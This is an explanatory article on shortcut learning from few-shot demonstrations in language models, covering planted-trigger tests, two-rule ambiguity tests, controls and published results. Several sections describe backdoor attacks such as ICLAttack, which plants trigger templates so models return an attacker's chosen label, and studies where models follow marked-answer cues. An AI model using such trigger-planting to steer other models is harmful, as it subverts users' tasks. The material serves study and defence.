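# Shortcut learning from in-context demonstrations in large language models

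## What a shortcut in a few-shot prompt is

A large language model takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. People can give it a task by writing a few worked examples into the prompt, adding a new case without its answer, and letting the model continue the text. Shortcut learning occurs when an incidental property of the examples, such as a particular word or a writing style, correlates with their answers, and the model answers by that property instead of the one the user had in mind. The model then answers new cases correctly only when the same correlation holds for them.

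Picking up a task from the prompt is usually called in-context learning. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which used the term when presenting OpenAI's GPT-3. A demonstration is an input with its answer. A few-shot prompt holds a handful of demonstrations followed by a new input; a "4-shot" prompt has four, and a zero-shot prompt has none, only an instruction. GPT-3 typically had room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. The demonstrations do not change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. They affect the answer only by being part of the text that the model continues.

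### From demonstrations to an answer

Call the inputs of the k demonstrations x₁ to xₖ, their answers y₁ to yₖ, and the new input x. In classification the possible answers form a short list Y, with a label word such as "positive" or "1" standing for each class. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define the prediction as the candidate with the highest probability given everything in the prompt:

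$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

For a film review with two classes, this means computing how probable "positive" and "negative" are as the next word after the whole prompt, and choosing the more probable one. If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*). If the prompt includes an instruction, it goes to the right of the conditioning bar with the demonstrations.

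Every word to the right of the bar in the formula can change the result, including words that the prompt's author put there by accident. The formula does not distinguish the parts of the input that should matter from the rest.

### Two rules that fit the same four reviews

Suppose a user wants to sort film reviews by sentiment and writes this 4-shot prompt:

```
Review: A tender, funny film with a perfect ending. water
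Label: positive

Review: Two hours of speeches and not one good scene.
Label: negative

Review: The plot is clumsy and the acting is worse.
Label: negative

Review: Superb cast, and the story never drags. water
Label: positive

Review: I left halfway through, bored and annoyed. water
Label:
```

The rule "positive if the reviewer liked the film" labels all four demonstrations correctly, and so does the rule "positive if the review ends in *water*". On the fifth review, the first rule gives "negative" and the second gives "positive". Sentiment is the intended feature, the property that the user wants to decide the answer. The rule about "water" is a shortcut because it fits the demonstrations but relies on a cue other than the intended feature, and it fails when the two indicate different labels.

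Relying on the closing word is a shortcut only because of the user's purpose, which the prompt does not state. Someone who marks messages with that word and wants a model to detect the mark could write the same four demonstrations and would want "positive" for the fifth message. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts that are ambiguous in this way on purpose. In its opening example, all the texts labeled 1 are positive film reviews and all those labeled 0 are negative restaurant reviews, so the labels fit both sentiment and topic, and a user might want either. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) uses the broader term "task ambiguity" for any case where more than one task is consistent with the prompt or the examples.

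More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, and a little probability shows why. Let a learner weigh the sentiment rule S against the water rule W by Bayes' theorem, with neither rule making any particular review more likely to turn up. After k demonstrations the odds are

$$\frac{p(S \mid \text{demonstrations})}{p(W \mid \text{demonstrations})} = \frac{p(S)}{p(W)} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, S)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, W)}$$

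Both rules give each label the same probability, so every factor in the product is 1. The odds therefore stay the same however many of these demonstrations the prompt contains, and the learner's choice between the rules depends only on its prior preference.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, worked out an exact case in which the task could be addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 17. The input (0, 0) produces 0 under all three, so a prompt of such examples gives no evidence about which task is intended, however long it is. When the three results differ, one example showing the correct sum multiplies the odds of addition over either other task by 304. This figure uses the experiment's assumption that answers are right 95% of the time and errors are spread evenly over the other 16 numbers.

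Something similar happens in full-sized models. Tong and colleagues asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to match countries with sports. When several rules could explain the demonstrations, accuracy fell from 26.5% with two demonstrations to 20.2% with eight. When the demonstrations identified the rule, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 60.2%. The two sets of demonstrations used different country–sport pairs, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap. On a second task, matching companies with people, accuracy was about 71% with just two ambiguous demonstrations, presumably because the model already tended towards the right rule.

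Researchers still disagree about whether language models behave as Bayesian learners. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain in-context learning as inferring a hidden concept that the examples share. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, a consistency condition that a Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. The point of the toy prompt holds either way, because if two rules fit the demonstrations equally well, any learner that prefers one of them gets that preference from something other than the fit.

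### Three cases that often share one name

The literature on misleading prompts often treats three different situations as one. The toy prompt is an example of the first, a shortcut in the strict sense, because every label is correct and a cue appears with one class. A model can still use the intended rule, which fits all four demonstrations and gives the correct label for the fifth review.

If we delete "water" everywhere and change the mix of labels to, say, three positive reviews and one negative, the labels are still correct, but a wrong "positive" may now come from the label count rather than from anything in the review. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) report that GPT-2 and GPT-3 tended to give answers that were frequent in the prompt, stood in a particular position in it, or were common in the models' training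 text. Unusual label words can also act as this kind of shortcut, because replacing "positive" with a rare word or a bare symbol changes how probable the answer is, regardless of the review.

In the remaining case, the labels are wrong. If somebody marks both admiring reviews "negative" and both hostile ones "positive", the intended rule no longer fits the demonstrations, and a model that follows them has learned the rule they show. Its answer is an error only if the model should have relied on its prior knowledge over the demonstrations. No such judgment is needed for a true shortcut, because the correct answer agrees with the demonstrations.

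Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, define a cue as text that points to one answer option without valid evidence for it. This definition covers both wrongly labelled few-shot examples and squares used as spurious markers in few-shot examples. Their test set lists the two as separate cue types, but their summary figure for cue types outside the training data is an average over five, including these two, a planted earlier answer and a distracting fact. The average is a sensible measure of cue-following in general, but the result for the squares alone is the relevant one for shortcuts in the strict sense.

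### Instinctive and acquired shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest classification, dividing shortcuts by origin. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences that a model has from its training, whatever the demonstrations contain. Acquired shortcuts come from patterns in the demonstrations.

| Group | Type | What pulls the answer | Example |
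|---|---|---|---|
| Instinctive | Vanilla-label bias | The label name itself | A common word beats a rare one |
| Instinctive | Context-label bias | Format and order of the prompt | Results change when "Passage: text" loses its colon |
| Instinctive | Domain-label bias | Prior knowledge about the task | The word "positive" suggests sentiment analysis |
| Instinctive | Reasoning-label bias | A superficial route to the answer | The model skips a step in a multi-step question |
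| Acquired | Lexicon | A word or sign | "Water" in the toy prompt |
| Acquired | Concept | A kind of thing in the text | Cities go with negative labels, countries with positive |
| Acquired | Overlap | Words that two texts share | Shared words suggest that one sentence follows from the other |
| Acquired | Position | Where a piece of text stands | The answer always sits in the opening lines |
| Acquired | Text style | Manner of writing | Shakespearean English goes with one label |
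| Acquired | Group dynamics | The other labels or options | "A" is the answer in most demonstrations |

The division between acquired and instinctive shortcuts does not match the three cases above. A majority of "A" answers counts as acquired, but sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations counts as instinctive, so effects of the label set fall into both categories. None of the acquired types covers wrong labels. The boundary is not firm either, since Song and colleagues themselves suspect that instinctive preferences make some acquired shortcuts easier to pick up.

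The distinction still matters in testing, because an answer of "positive" to the fifth review in the toy prompt has at least three possible explanations. The model may have relied on the word "water". It may have repeated the answer from the last demonstration, which is positive; the survey cites evidence that models tend to repeat answers near the end of the prompt. Or it may favour the word "positive" even without demonstrations.

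A model's lean towards one label can also hide the cue's effect. If it leans strongly towards "negative", it will get the fifth review right even if "water" pulls it somewhat towards "positive". It helps to run the same prompt without "water" anywhere and compare the probabilities. Suppose "positive" gets 0.55 without the word and 0.60 with it. The answer is wrong both times, and the cue adds only 0.05 to the probability of "positive".

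Instinctive preferences are harder to remove than to measure. One study in the survey found that demonstrations could not overcome the effects of label relationships learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Song and colleagues therefore advise researchers to reduce or eliminate instinctive shortcuts before drawing conclusions about acquired ones.

### Shortcuts in the weights

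Most earlier research concerned fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters by training it further on examples of one task. Du and colleagues describe a well-known example in natural language inference, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Words such as "no" and "never" are associated with contradiction in the training data, and fine-tuned models tend to predict a contradiction whenever such a word appears. BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, loses more than 20% of its accuracy on language-understanding tasks when the test data doesn't resemble the training data.

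The problem persists in newer models. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and put a search-related marker in its factual training questions. The agent then made many more needless searches on mathematics problems that contained the marker. A code-related marker in the mathematics training questions had almost no such effect on factual questions, so a cue in the data does not always become a shortcut.

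A shortcut in the weights affects every prompt that contains the cue until someone retrains the model, whereas one in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt. In the earlier example, removing "water" from two demonstrations eliminates the shortcut. Partly for this reason, Brown and colleagues listed as an advantage of few-shot prompting that a model is less likely to learn an overly narrow pattern from a large but narrow dataset.

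When a prompt has few demonstrations, however, a shortcut can arise by chance. Suppose half of all reviews have some property unrelated to sentiment. That property will line up perfectly with the labels of four demonstrations, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. With sixteen demonstrations, this happens one time in 32,768. A review has many such properties (its length, its final punctuation mark, whether it names an actor), so a 4-shot prompt will quite likely contain an accidental shortcut. Training on scarce data has the same weakness. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) starts from the observation that a few labelled examples may not separate the intended rule from a misleading one.

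### Model size, families and instruction tuning

The size of a model is its number of parameters, so "13B" means 13 billion parameters. A model family is a set of models that one developer built at several sizes to a common design. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million parameters in 12 layers to 175 billion in 96 layers. Tang and colleagues, who planted cues in prompts to see whether models would follow them, used two GPT-2 models and four of Meta's OPT models, which ranged from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Models within a family differ mainly in size, but comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another also compares their training data and designs.

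The other thing to check is the model's training stage. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Such models are often labeled in their names, as with Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Gupta and colleagues used. Si and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, but these also differed in their pretraining data, so a gap between them may not be due to instruction tuning alone. Instruction tuning may add shortcuts as well as remove them. Song and colleagues list it among the possible sources of instinctive shortcuts, because a model can learn spurious correlations from the instructions themselves.

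## Testing with a planted trigger

A wrong answer to the fifth review in the toy prompt has several possible explanations. An experimenter can tell them apart by planting the cue and testing the same reviews with and without it. Tang and colleagues designed such a test in 2023. To their knowledge, nobody had previously studied shortcut learning in models whose parameters stay fixed.

### The procedure

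The planted cue is the trigger. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a trigger and a target class. The trigger should have no bearing on the right answer. For sentiment, it can be a meaningless word or a neutral sentence.
2. Insert the trigger in the demonstrations of the target class and leave all labels correct.
3. Insert the same trigger in test inputs that belong to the other class. These inputs form the anti-shortcut test set.
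4. Compare accuracy on this set with clean accuracy. The difference is the shortcut drop.

In symbols, let x be an input with the words w₁ to wₙ, and let s be the trigger. Inserting s after the j-th word gives

$$e(x, s) = (w_1, \ldots, w_j, s, w_{j+1}, \ldots, w_n), \qquad 0 \le j \le n$$

With j = n the trigger comes at the end, as "water" does in the toy prompt.

Tang and colleagues ran the test on their two GPT-2 and four OPT models, all base models. They used four classification datasets. SST2 and MR contain film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and OLID contains social media posts marked as offensive or not. The main experiments used 4-shot prompts with the trigger at the end of the text. Because few-shot accuracy varies a lot with the choice of demonstrations, they first tried all their prompts on validation data (examples set aside for such choices), kept the ten best for each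 dataset, and averaged the results. This reduces noise, but the main figures come from prompts that work well, and a user's first attempt may not work as well.

They tried six types of trigger:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Letters | "cf", "mn", "pbx" |
| Signs | "&", "=", ")" |
| Common words | "the", "water", "people" |
| Rare words | "Kinnikuman", "solipsism", "serendipity" |
| Sentence | "This is a sentence trigger." |
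| Text style | Shakespearean or Bible English |

### Two controls and four accuracies

A drop on the anti-shortcut test set could have causes other than the model learning the cue from the demonstrations. The trigger word may make a review harder to classify, or its presence in the demonstrations may make the model do worse on every review, with or without the trigger. Tang and colleagues ran a control for each possibility.

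In the prompt-only control, the demonstrations contain the trigger and the test inputs do not. Tang and colleagues state that accuracy changed by less than 5 points on all datasets. Their figures include one larger change, for GPT2-large on SST2 with the sentence trigger, but it is a rise of 6.44 points and so cannot explain a drop in accuracy. In the test-only control, the test inputs contain the trigger and the demonstrations do not. They report differences of less than 4 points but do not give the individual figures.

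An invented example shows how to combine the results. Suppose a model labels the same set of negative reviews under four conditions, with "positive" as the target class:

| Trigger in the demonstrations | Trigger in the test inputs | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 90% |
| No | Yes | 87% |
| Yes | No | 89% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

The shortcut drop is 30 points, from 90 to 60. To find the part that depends on the demonstrations, take what the trigger in the test inputs costs when the demonstrations contain it too, and subtract what it costs when they do not:

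$$(89 - 60) - (90 - 87) = 29 - 3 = 26 \text{ points}$$

The other 4 points are damage that the trigger does by itself, 3 in the test inputs and 1 in the prompt.

Leaving out either control could produce a false alarm. If the test-only accuracy were 62% instead of 87%, the shortcut drop would still be 30 points, but the effect would shrink to (89 − 60) − (90 − 62) = 1 point, because the trigger would make the reviews harder to classify even when it was absent from the demonstrations. If the prompt-only accuracy were 64% instead of 89%, the effect would also be (64 − 60) − (90 − 87) = 1 point, because the trigger would damage the prompt and lower accuracy even on reviews without the trigger.

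Tang and colleagues report drops from clean accuracy without making this subtraction. It would make little difference to their large drops. But OPT-2.7B lost only 0.82 points on SST2 with the word trigger, which is well within the changes seen in the controls, so this result is not evidence of a shortcut.

All four accuracies should come from the same test inputs. Tang and colleagues do not specify whether their anti-shortcut accuracy covers only the reviews with a trigger or the whole test set. This can matter because a model that answers "positive" 80% of the time, whatever the review, would score 50% on a balanced test set and 20% on the negative reviews alone. Comparing those two figures would show a 30-point drop even without a trigger. The small differences in the test-only control are evidence against a bias this simple.

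The prompt-only control could miss another kind of bias, in which the trigger makes the model favour "positive" for every review. Accuracy then rises on positive reviews and falls on negative ones, so the average over both may not change. Using only negative reviews, as in the invented example, reveals the bias. Repeating the test with "negative" as the target class is a useful further check.

Sampling error also grows when a result combines four accuracies. With 500 reviews in each condition, the 26-point result in the example would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way if the four samples were independent. Using the same reviews in every condition usually narrows that margin, but the choice of demonstrations adds further variation.

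### Accuracy below chance

In the main experiments, GPT2-large classified the film reviews in MR with 63.46% accuracy without a trigger, but only 22.01% on the anti-shortcut test set with a one-word trigger. When only the prompt contained the trigger, accuracy rose by 2.53 points, so the trigger had not made the demonstrations useless.

With two classes, random guessing gets about half the answers right, so a trigger that only made the model's answers more random should push accuracy towards 50%. At 22%, the model is wrong on nearly four reviews in five, which is only possible if it is responding to something that points to the wrong label. Given the controls, the trigger is the likely cause. With the sentence trigger, accuracy on the same dataset fell further, to 10.73%.

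The trigger sentence caused a larger drop than the trigger word in 21 of the 22 comparisons that Tang and colleagues report. The gap was sometimes large, as on product reviews, where OPT-6.7B lost 5.39 points with the word and 49.19 with the sentence. Testing only the word might have made this model seem nearly immune.

Small drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret when a model cannot do the task even without the trigger. GPT2-base had a clean accuracy of 50.21% on SST2 and lost 0.21 points with the word trigger, but this small drop is little evidence of robustness. On product reviews, the sentence trigger lowered the same model's accuracy from 52.38% to 9.86%, so a model at chance level can still follow a cue. Drops also tended to grow with model size, although that comparison has its own complications.

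### What strengthens the effect

Tang and colleagues then varied one feature of the test at a time, mostly with the sentence trigger. On SST2, the drop was largest with the trigger at the end of the text, smaller at the beginning, and smallest when the position was random. The end of the text is right before the label, which may make the association easier to pick up. A fixed position also seems to help, since a trigger at the beginning did more harm than one at a random position, even though it is further from the label than most random positions.

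Repeating a word trigger two, four or eight times also increased the drop. The choice of word or sign mattered less. Letters, symbols, common words and rare words had broadly similar effects, except that the effect was much larger for symbols on GPT2-base and slightly larger for rare words on the OPT models.

The drop became smaller as the number of demonstrations grew from two to eight. Three of the OPT models had their largest drop with two demonstrations, though OPT-13B had its largest with four. The odds calculation for the toy prompt does not predict this trend, so something else must favour the intended rule in longer prompts. Perhaps more examples make it easier for the model to recognise the task as sentiment analysis.

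The effect was stable across four prompt templates, which used "Review" or "Input" before the text and "positive/negative" or "good/bad" as label words. Tang and colleagues also sorted prompts into good, medium and bad by their accuracy on validation data, and even the good ones were vulnerable. Choosing demonstrations by clean accuracy therefore does not protect against a cue that those demonstrations happen to share.

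Oddly, in 8-shot prompts, a single triggered demonstration caused a larger drop than four. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can pick up a cue they have seen only once. That would explain why one demonstration is enough to cause a drop, but not why the drop is smaller with four.

If only fit to the demonstrations mattered, the result should be the opposite. When all four positive demonstrations end in the trigger, the rule "positive if the trigger is present, otherwise negative" labels all eight demonstrations correctly. When only one does, this rule mislabels the other three positive demonstrations. The more complicated rule "positive if the trigger is present, otherwise judge by sentiment" still fits all eight, but so does judging by sentiment alone. The position of the single triggered demonstration might be responsible, because models tend to give extra weight to the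 end of a prompt. Placing it in each of the eight positions, with both controls each time, would test this. Until someone does so, the finding is a poor basis for advice on how many demonstrations must contain a cue before it becomes dangerous.

### Style as a trigger

A word such as "water" looks out of place at the end of a review, but a writing style can coincide with a label by accident, for example when a user takes all the positive examples from a literary magazine and all the negative ones from a web forum. Tang and colleagues consider style the kind of shortcut most likely to arise in real use. They rewrote texts in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, and both styles caused a noticeable drop in performance.

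A style trigger is harder to test than a single-word trigger because it changes the whole text. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's true label. If a hostile review no longer reads as hostile in biblical English, "positive" may be a reasonable answer, and the test would wrongly count it as an error. The test-only control is essential because it shows how the model labels the same rewritten reviews after ordinary demonstrations. Asking people to relabel a sample of these reviews would also help.

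According to *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), a style far from the dataset's usual one, such as that of the Bible, may work better as a trigger but is easier to spot as an outlier. Both papers study classifiers that learn the trigger in training, so they are only indirect evidence about few-shot prompts. A mild difference in style is probably a more informative test of realistic risk than Shakespeare's style, even if the drop is smaller.

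### Marking a name with "##"

The procedure also works when the answer is part of the input instead of a class. In slot filling, a model must find a particular item in a text, such as the director's name in a question about a film. Tang and colleagues placed "##" on both sides of the director's name in the demonstrations. In the test inputs, they placed the marks around an actor's name, so that a model relying on them would return the actor. In a second task, where the model had to find the departure date in questions about flights, they marked a randomly chosen word.

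Most of the drops were smaller than in classification, and all but one were between 1.3 and 16.4 points. The exception was GPT2-large, whose accuracy on directors fell from 76.88% to 32.48% with a word trigger. Tang and colleagues suggest that the marks had less effect because their position varied from text to text. This is consistent with the weaker results for random positions in classification.

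An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right name or date, so returning the marked actor and returning half of the director's name were both scored as wrong. Counting how often the model returns the marked words would measure the shortcut more directly. The same applies to any task with more than two possible answers, because only some errors will match the answer that the cue suggests.

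### Limits of the 2023 experiments

Tang and colleagues tested GPT-2 models, released in 2019, and OPT models, released in 2022. None of them was instruction-tuned, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. The two GPT-2 models labelled every post in OLID as offensive, so the results for that dataset cover only OPT.

The range of tasks is also narrow. Tang and colleagues left out natural language inference, because few-shot prompting worked poorly for it, and tasks where the models heavily favoured one label. Other researchers have since filled part of the gap with two benchmarks listed by Song and colleagues. Shortcut Suite covers word, overlap, position and style shortcuts in natural language inference, and Shortcut Maze covers word, style and concept shortcuts in text classification.

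Tang and colleagues are also inconsistent about their main word trigger, which they give as "water" when describing the set-up and "movie" when presenting the results. The difference matters because film reviews already contain the word "movie", so it may appear in demonstrations of both classes and in supposedly clean test inputs, which would weaken its link with the target label. In a product review, it would stand out. A replication should test both words, and readers should not infer much from differences between datasets in the word results. The results for the sentence trigger are more consistent, although its wording also varies slightly within the paper.

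The main results are averages over ten prompts, with no measure of spread. A drop of 15 points could mean that every prompt lost about 15, or that two prompts collapsed and the other eight barely changed, so a user with one prompt can't tell from the average how large a drop to expect.

### The same test on newer models

Security researchers run a similar experiment, called a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants a trigger that later makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version called ICLAttack, which keeps the labels correct, as Tang and colleagues do. In one variant, the trigger is the wording of the prompt around the text. The attacker uses a special template for some negative demonstrations and for the new input, so the user's own text stays unchanged. A user could create this shortcut by accident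 when combining demonstrations from two sources with different formats.

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, ran ICLAttack on a wider range of models. They measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from the other class that the model assigns to the target class. For film reviews in SST2, with no defence in place, they found:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
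|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 91.27% | 99.78% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.63% | 93.26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.73% | 47.63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.35% | 6.86% |
| GPT-4o | 98.37% | 7.16% |

The attack success rate includes ordinary mistakes. GPT-3.5 is wrong on 4.65% of clean inputs, so the trigger may account for only about 2 points of its 6.86% rate. For GPT-4o the difference is about 5.5 points. These are rough estimates, since a model's errors may not be spread evenly over the two classes. The trigger that almost completely controlled OPT-6.7B had little effect on either GPT model. The models differ in training data, design and instruction tuning, so the table cannot show which of these caused the difference.

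Both sets of experiments include OPT-6.7B, but the results differ widely. In a two-class task, an attack success rate of 99.78% means an accuracy of 0.22% on the triggered inputs. Tang and colleagues' sentence trigger left the model with 69.90% accuracy on the same dataset. The triggers and prompts differed, and Tang and colleagues may have averaged over a different set of reviews. A figure for one model's susceptibility therefore means little without the details of the test.

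Some tests with a trigger in the demonstrations do not measure a shortcut in the strict sense. *DecodingTrust* (2023) includes tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the triggered demonstrations have the attacker's target label, whether or not it is correct. According to *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024), each prompt has 16 demonstrations, and the trigger appears in either eight or all of them. When all 16 have the trigger, they also all have the same label, so a model could repeat that label without using the trigger.

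*DecodingTrust* also tests natural language inference with cues in the sentence structure instead of planted words. GPT-3.5 was more easily misled than GPT-4, but correlations between some cues and the labels improved the models' performance.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports the closest test on more recent models. The prompts began with easy multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option. The final question, from the general-knowledge test MMLU, had a square beside an option that might be wrong. All ten models wrote out their reasoning before answering. When the square was beside an option the model had not originally chosen, DeepSeek R1 switched to it in 12.9% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 43.5%, the highest rate.

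As a baseline, Chua and Evans added the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:", which changed the answer in only 1% to 4% of cases, so the squares had a real effect. But this baseline is not a test-only control. A square beside one option might attract some answers even without demonstrations, and the published rates do not separate that attraction from what the models learned in the prompt. The square's colour also mattered, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was about half as high (22.0%) with a white square.

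As with "water" in the toy prompt, following the square is a mistake only if the user wants something else. In one response, a Gemini model reasoned that the examples marked correct answers with a square and that the user wanted it to follow the pattern. An instruction such as "choose the correct answer and ignore any marks" would remove the ambiguity and make errors easier to interpret.

No published test yet seems to have used demonstrations to teach a trigger to models released in 2026. Gupta and colleagues (2026) included squares in few-shot examples, but they used Gemma and Llama models from 2024. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint, one of them a visual pattern. He measured how often a model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer, which doesn't show how often hints changed answers. How often the newest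 models would follow a word like "water" is therefore unknown.

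## Testing with examples that fit two rules

Ordinary demonstrations can contain cues that are less obvious than a stray "water" at the end of a review. For example, the texts of one class may happen to be longer, have more exclamation marks or mention food more often. To test cues of this kind, Si and colleagues chose unaltered texts so that two features predicted the labels equally well, then checked which feature the model's answers followed.

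### How the test works

Let h₁ be the intended feature, such as sentiment, and h₂ a competing one, such as the final punctuation mark. Each assigns an input the value 0 or 1. In every demonstration, the label y agrees with both:

$$y = h_1(x) = h_2(x)$$

If the two rules are sentiment and final punctuation, all the positive reviews might end in an exclamation mark and all the negative ones in a period. The prompt contains 16 demonstrations in random order, eight for each label. The label words are "0" and "1", which give no hint about the task.

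The two features disagree on each of the 1,200 test inputs. Half are positive reviews that end in a period, and half are negative reviews that end in an exclamation mark. If f(x) is the model's answer, its accuracy on a feature h is the share of test inputs where the answer matches that feature:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs with } f(x) = h(x)}{1200}$$

With two labels and two features that always indicate different labels, every answer matches exactly one feature, so the accuracies on the two features sum to 100%. The base model davinci, for example, matched the sentiment of about 1,180 reviews (98.3%) and the punctuation of the other 20 (1.7%). These figures are success rates only if the user has a particular task in mind.

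The test inputs are split evenly between the two labels so that a bias towards one label isn't mistaken for a preference for one feature. A model that always answers "1" scores 50% on both features. Si and colleagues also calibrated the label probabilities to correct for bias introduced by the prompt. A score near 50% is still ambiguous, because the model could be guessing or following each feature about half the time.

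### Which features GPT-3 followed

Si and colleagues ran the test in January 2023 on davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The table shows how often each model's answers matched the intended feature, averaged over three sets of demonstrations. Sampling error alone can shift a score by up to about 3 points either way, so scores close to 50% show no clear preference.

| Intended feature | Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
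|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant review | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Entailment | Length | 47.7% | 72.7% |
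| Entailment | Negation words | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Answer to a question | Sentence structure | 34.0% | 68.0% |
| Answer to a question | Passage length | 37.8% | 74.6% |
| Answer to a question | Question word | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| Answer to a question | Word overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |
| Toxicity | Length | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | Gender or sexuality | 47.9% | 45.9% |
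| Toxicity | Religion | 51.4% | 42.0% |
| Toxicity | Race | 53.0% | 50.9% |

Both models almost always followed sentiment, even though a rule about the last character is much simpler than a judgment about the whole review. This contradicts the idea that models always use the simplest cue. The exception was davinci, which followed sentiment only 56.1% of the time when the competing feature was the type of review. Topic is a natural way to sort texts, so this result does not suggest that davinci favors superficial details.

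The models differed on sentence pairs. In natural language inference, davinci's answers matched word overlap more often than entailment, but its strongest preference was for genre (such as government reports versus fiction), which is not a shallow cue in the way that overlap is. It had no clear preference between entailment and length, and it slightly favoured entailment over negation words. On yes/no questions about a passage, it leaned towards the competing feature in every comparison. Text-davinci-002 favoured the intended feature in all eight comparisons.

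Si and colleagues report no clear preference on toxicity. That fairly describes most of the results, but davinci leaned towards capitals and length.

Preferences like these also appear outside text classification. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-3 tends to treat functions as increasing, and that demonstrations can shift this tendency.

### Preference or ability

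The two-rule test clearly shows which rule a model prefers only when the model can apply both. Davinci may have followed word overlap because it could not judge entailment well enough to use it. Its low accuracy on entailment supports this explanation. Even when half the demonstrations fitted entailment and contradicted the competing feature, davinci averaged only 53.2%, while text-davinci-002 reached 77.5%.

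A useful check is to test the model on new inputs where the two rules agree. A model that uses either rule will do well on them, unlike a model that guesses. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) included this check in a test of grammar. They gave models eight demonstrations of turning a statement into a question. "The dogs have eaten" becomes "Have the dogs eaten?", which fits both "move the main auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the first auxiliary verb to the front". The rules disagree on a sentence such as "The dogs that have barked haven't eaten". The main auxiliary is "haven't", so the correct question begins with "Haven't", but the simpler first-auxiliary rule produces "Have".

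Most models did well on sentences where the rules agreed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-001 (an early instruction-tuned GPT-3) did not, so their errors on other sentences are weak evidence of which rule they followed. The other models varied widely in accuracy on sentences where the rules disagreed. According to Mueller and colleagues, training data and training method explained more of this variation than size did. Models trained on a lot of computer code tended to do better. For example, the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions.

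Training on code may also explain part of the gap between Si and colleagues' two models. Mueller and colleagues describe text-davinci-002 as an instruction-tuned version of code-davinci-002, a model trained on a large amount of code. But text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further with human feedback, did worse than text-davinci-002 where the rules disagreed, although Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

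### Why planted triggers look stronger

Davinci almost ignored punctuation, while GPT2-large followed a planted word on most reviews. The contrast is partly due to Tang and colleagues reporting how many points a trigger lowers accuracy, whereas Si and colleagues report how often the answers match each feature. OPT-13B lost 20.63 points on SST2 with the word trigger, but its accuracy was still 75.40%, which would count as a clear preference for sentiment in a two-rule test. GPT2-large's accuracy on SST2 with the same type of trigger was 12.20%.

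This conversion assumes that the accuracies cover only reviews with a trigger, and GPT2-large's results suggest that they do. With the trigger sentence only in the prompt, the model labelled 67.80% of the MR reviews correctly. If the test set is balanced, it labelled at least 35.6% of the target-class reviews correctly. Those reviews stay unchanged in the anti-shortcut test, so accuracy over the whole set would be at least 17.8%, but the reported accuracy is 10.73%.

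Even after the conversion, a real difference remains. With the sentence trigger, the four OPT models followed sentiment on 59% to 70% of film reviews, far below davinci's 98% against punctuation. On product reviews, three of the four fell below 50%, and OPT-2.7B fell to 31%. Several differences between the experiments could be responsible:

- **Cue.** Tang and colleagues repeated the same odd text in several demonstrations, and this stands out more than a period or an exclamation mark. Position is an unlikely explanation, because the punctuation also came at the end of the review.
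- **Task.** Both experiments include sentiment in film reviews, so the task alone cannot explain the difference. Davinci's weaker results on sentence pairs do show that a preference for the intended feature on one task may not carry over to another.
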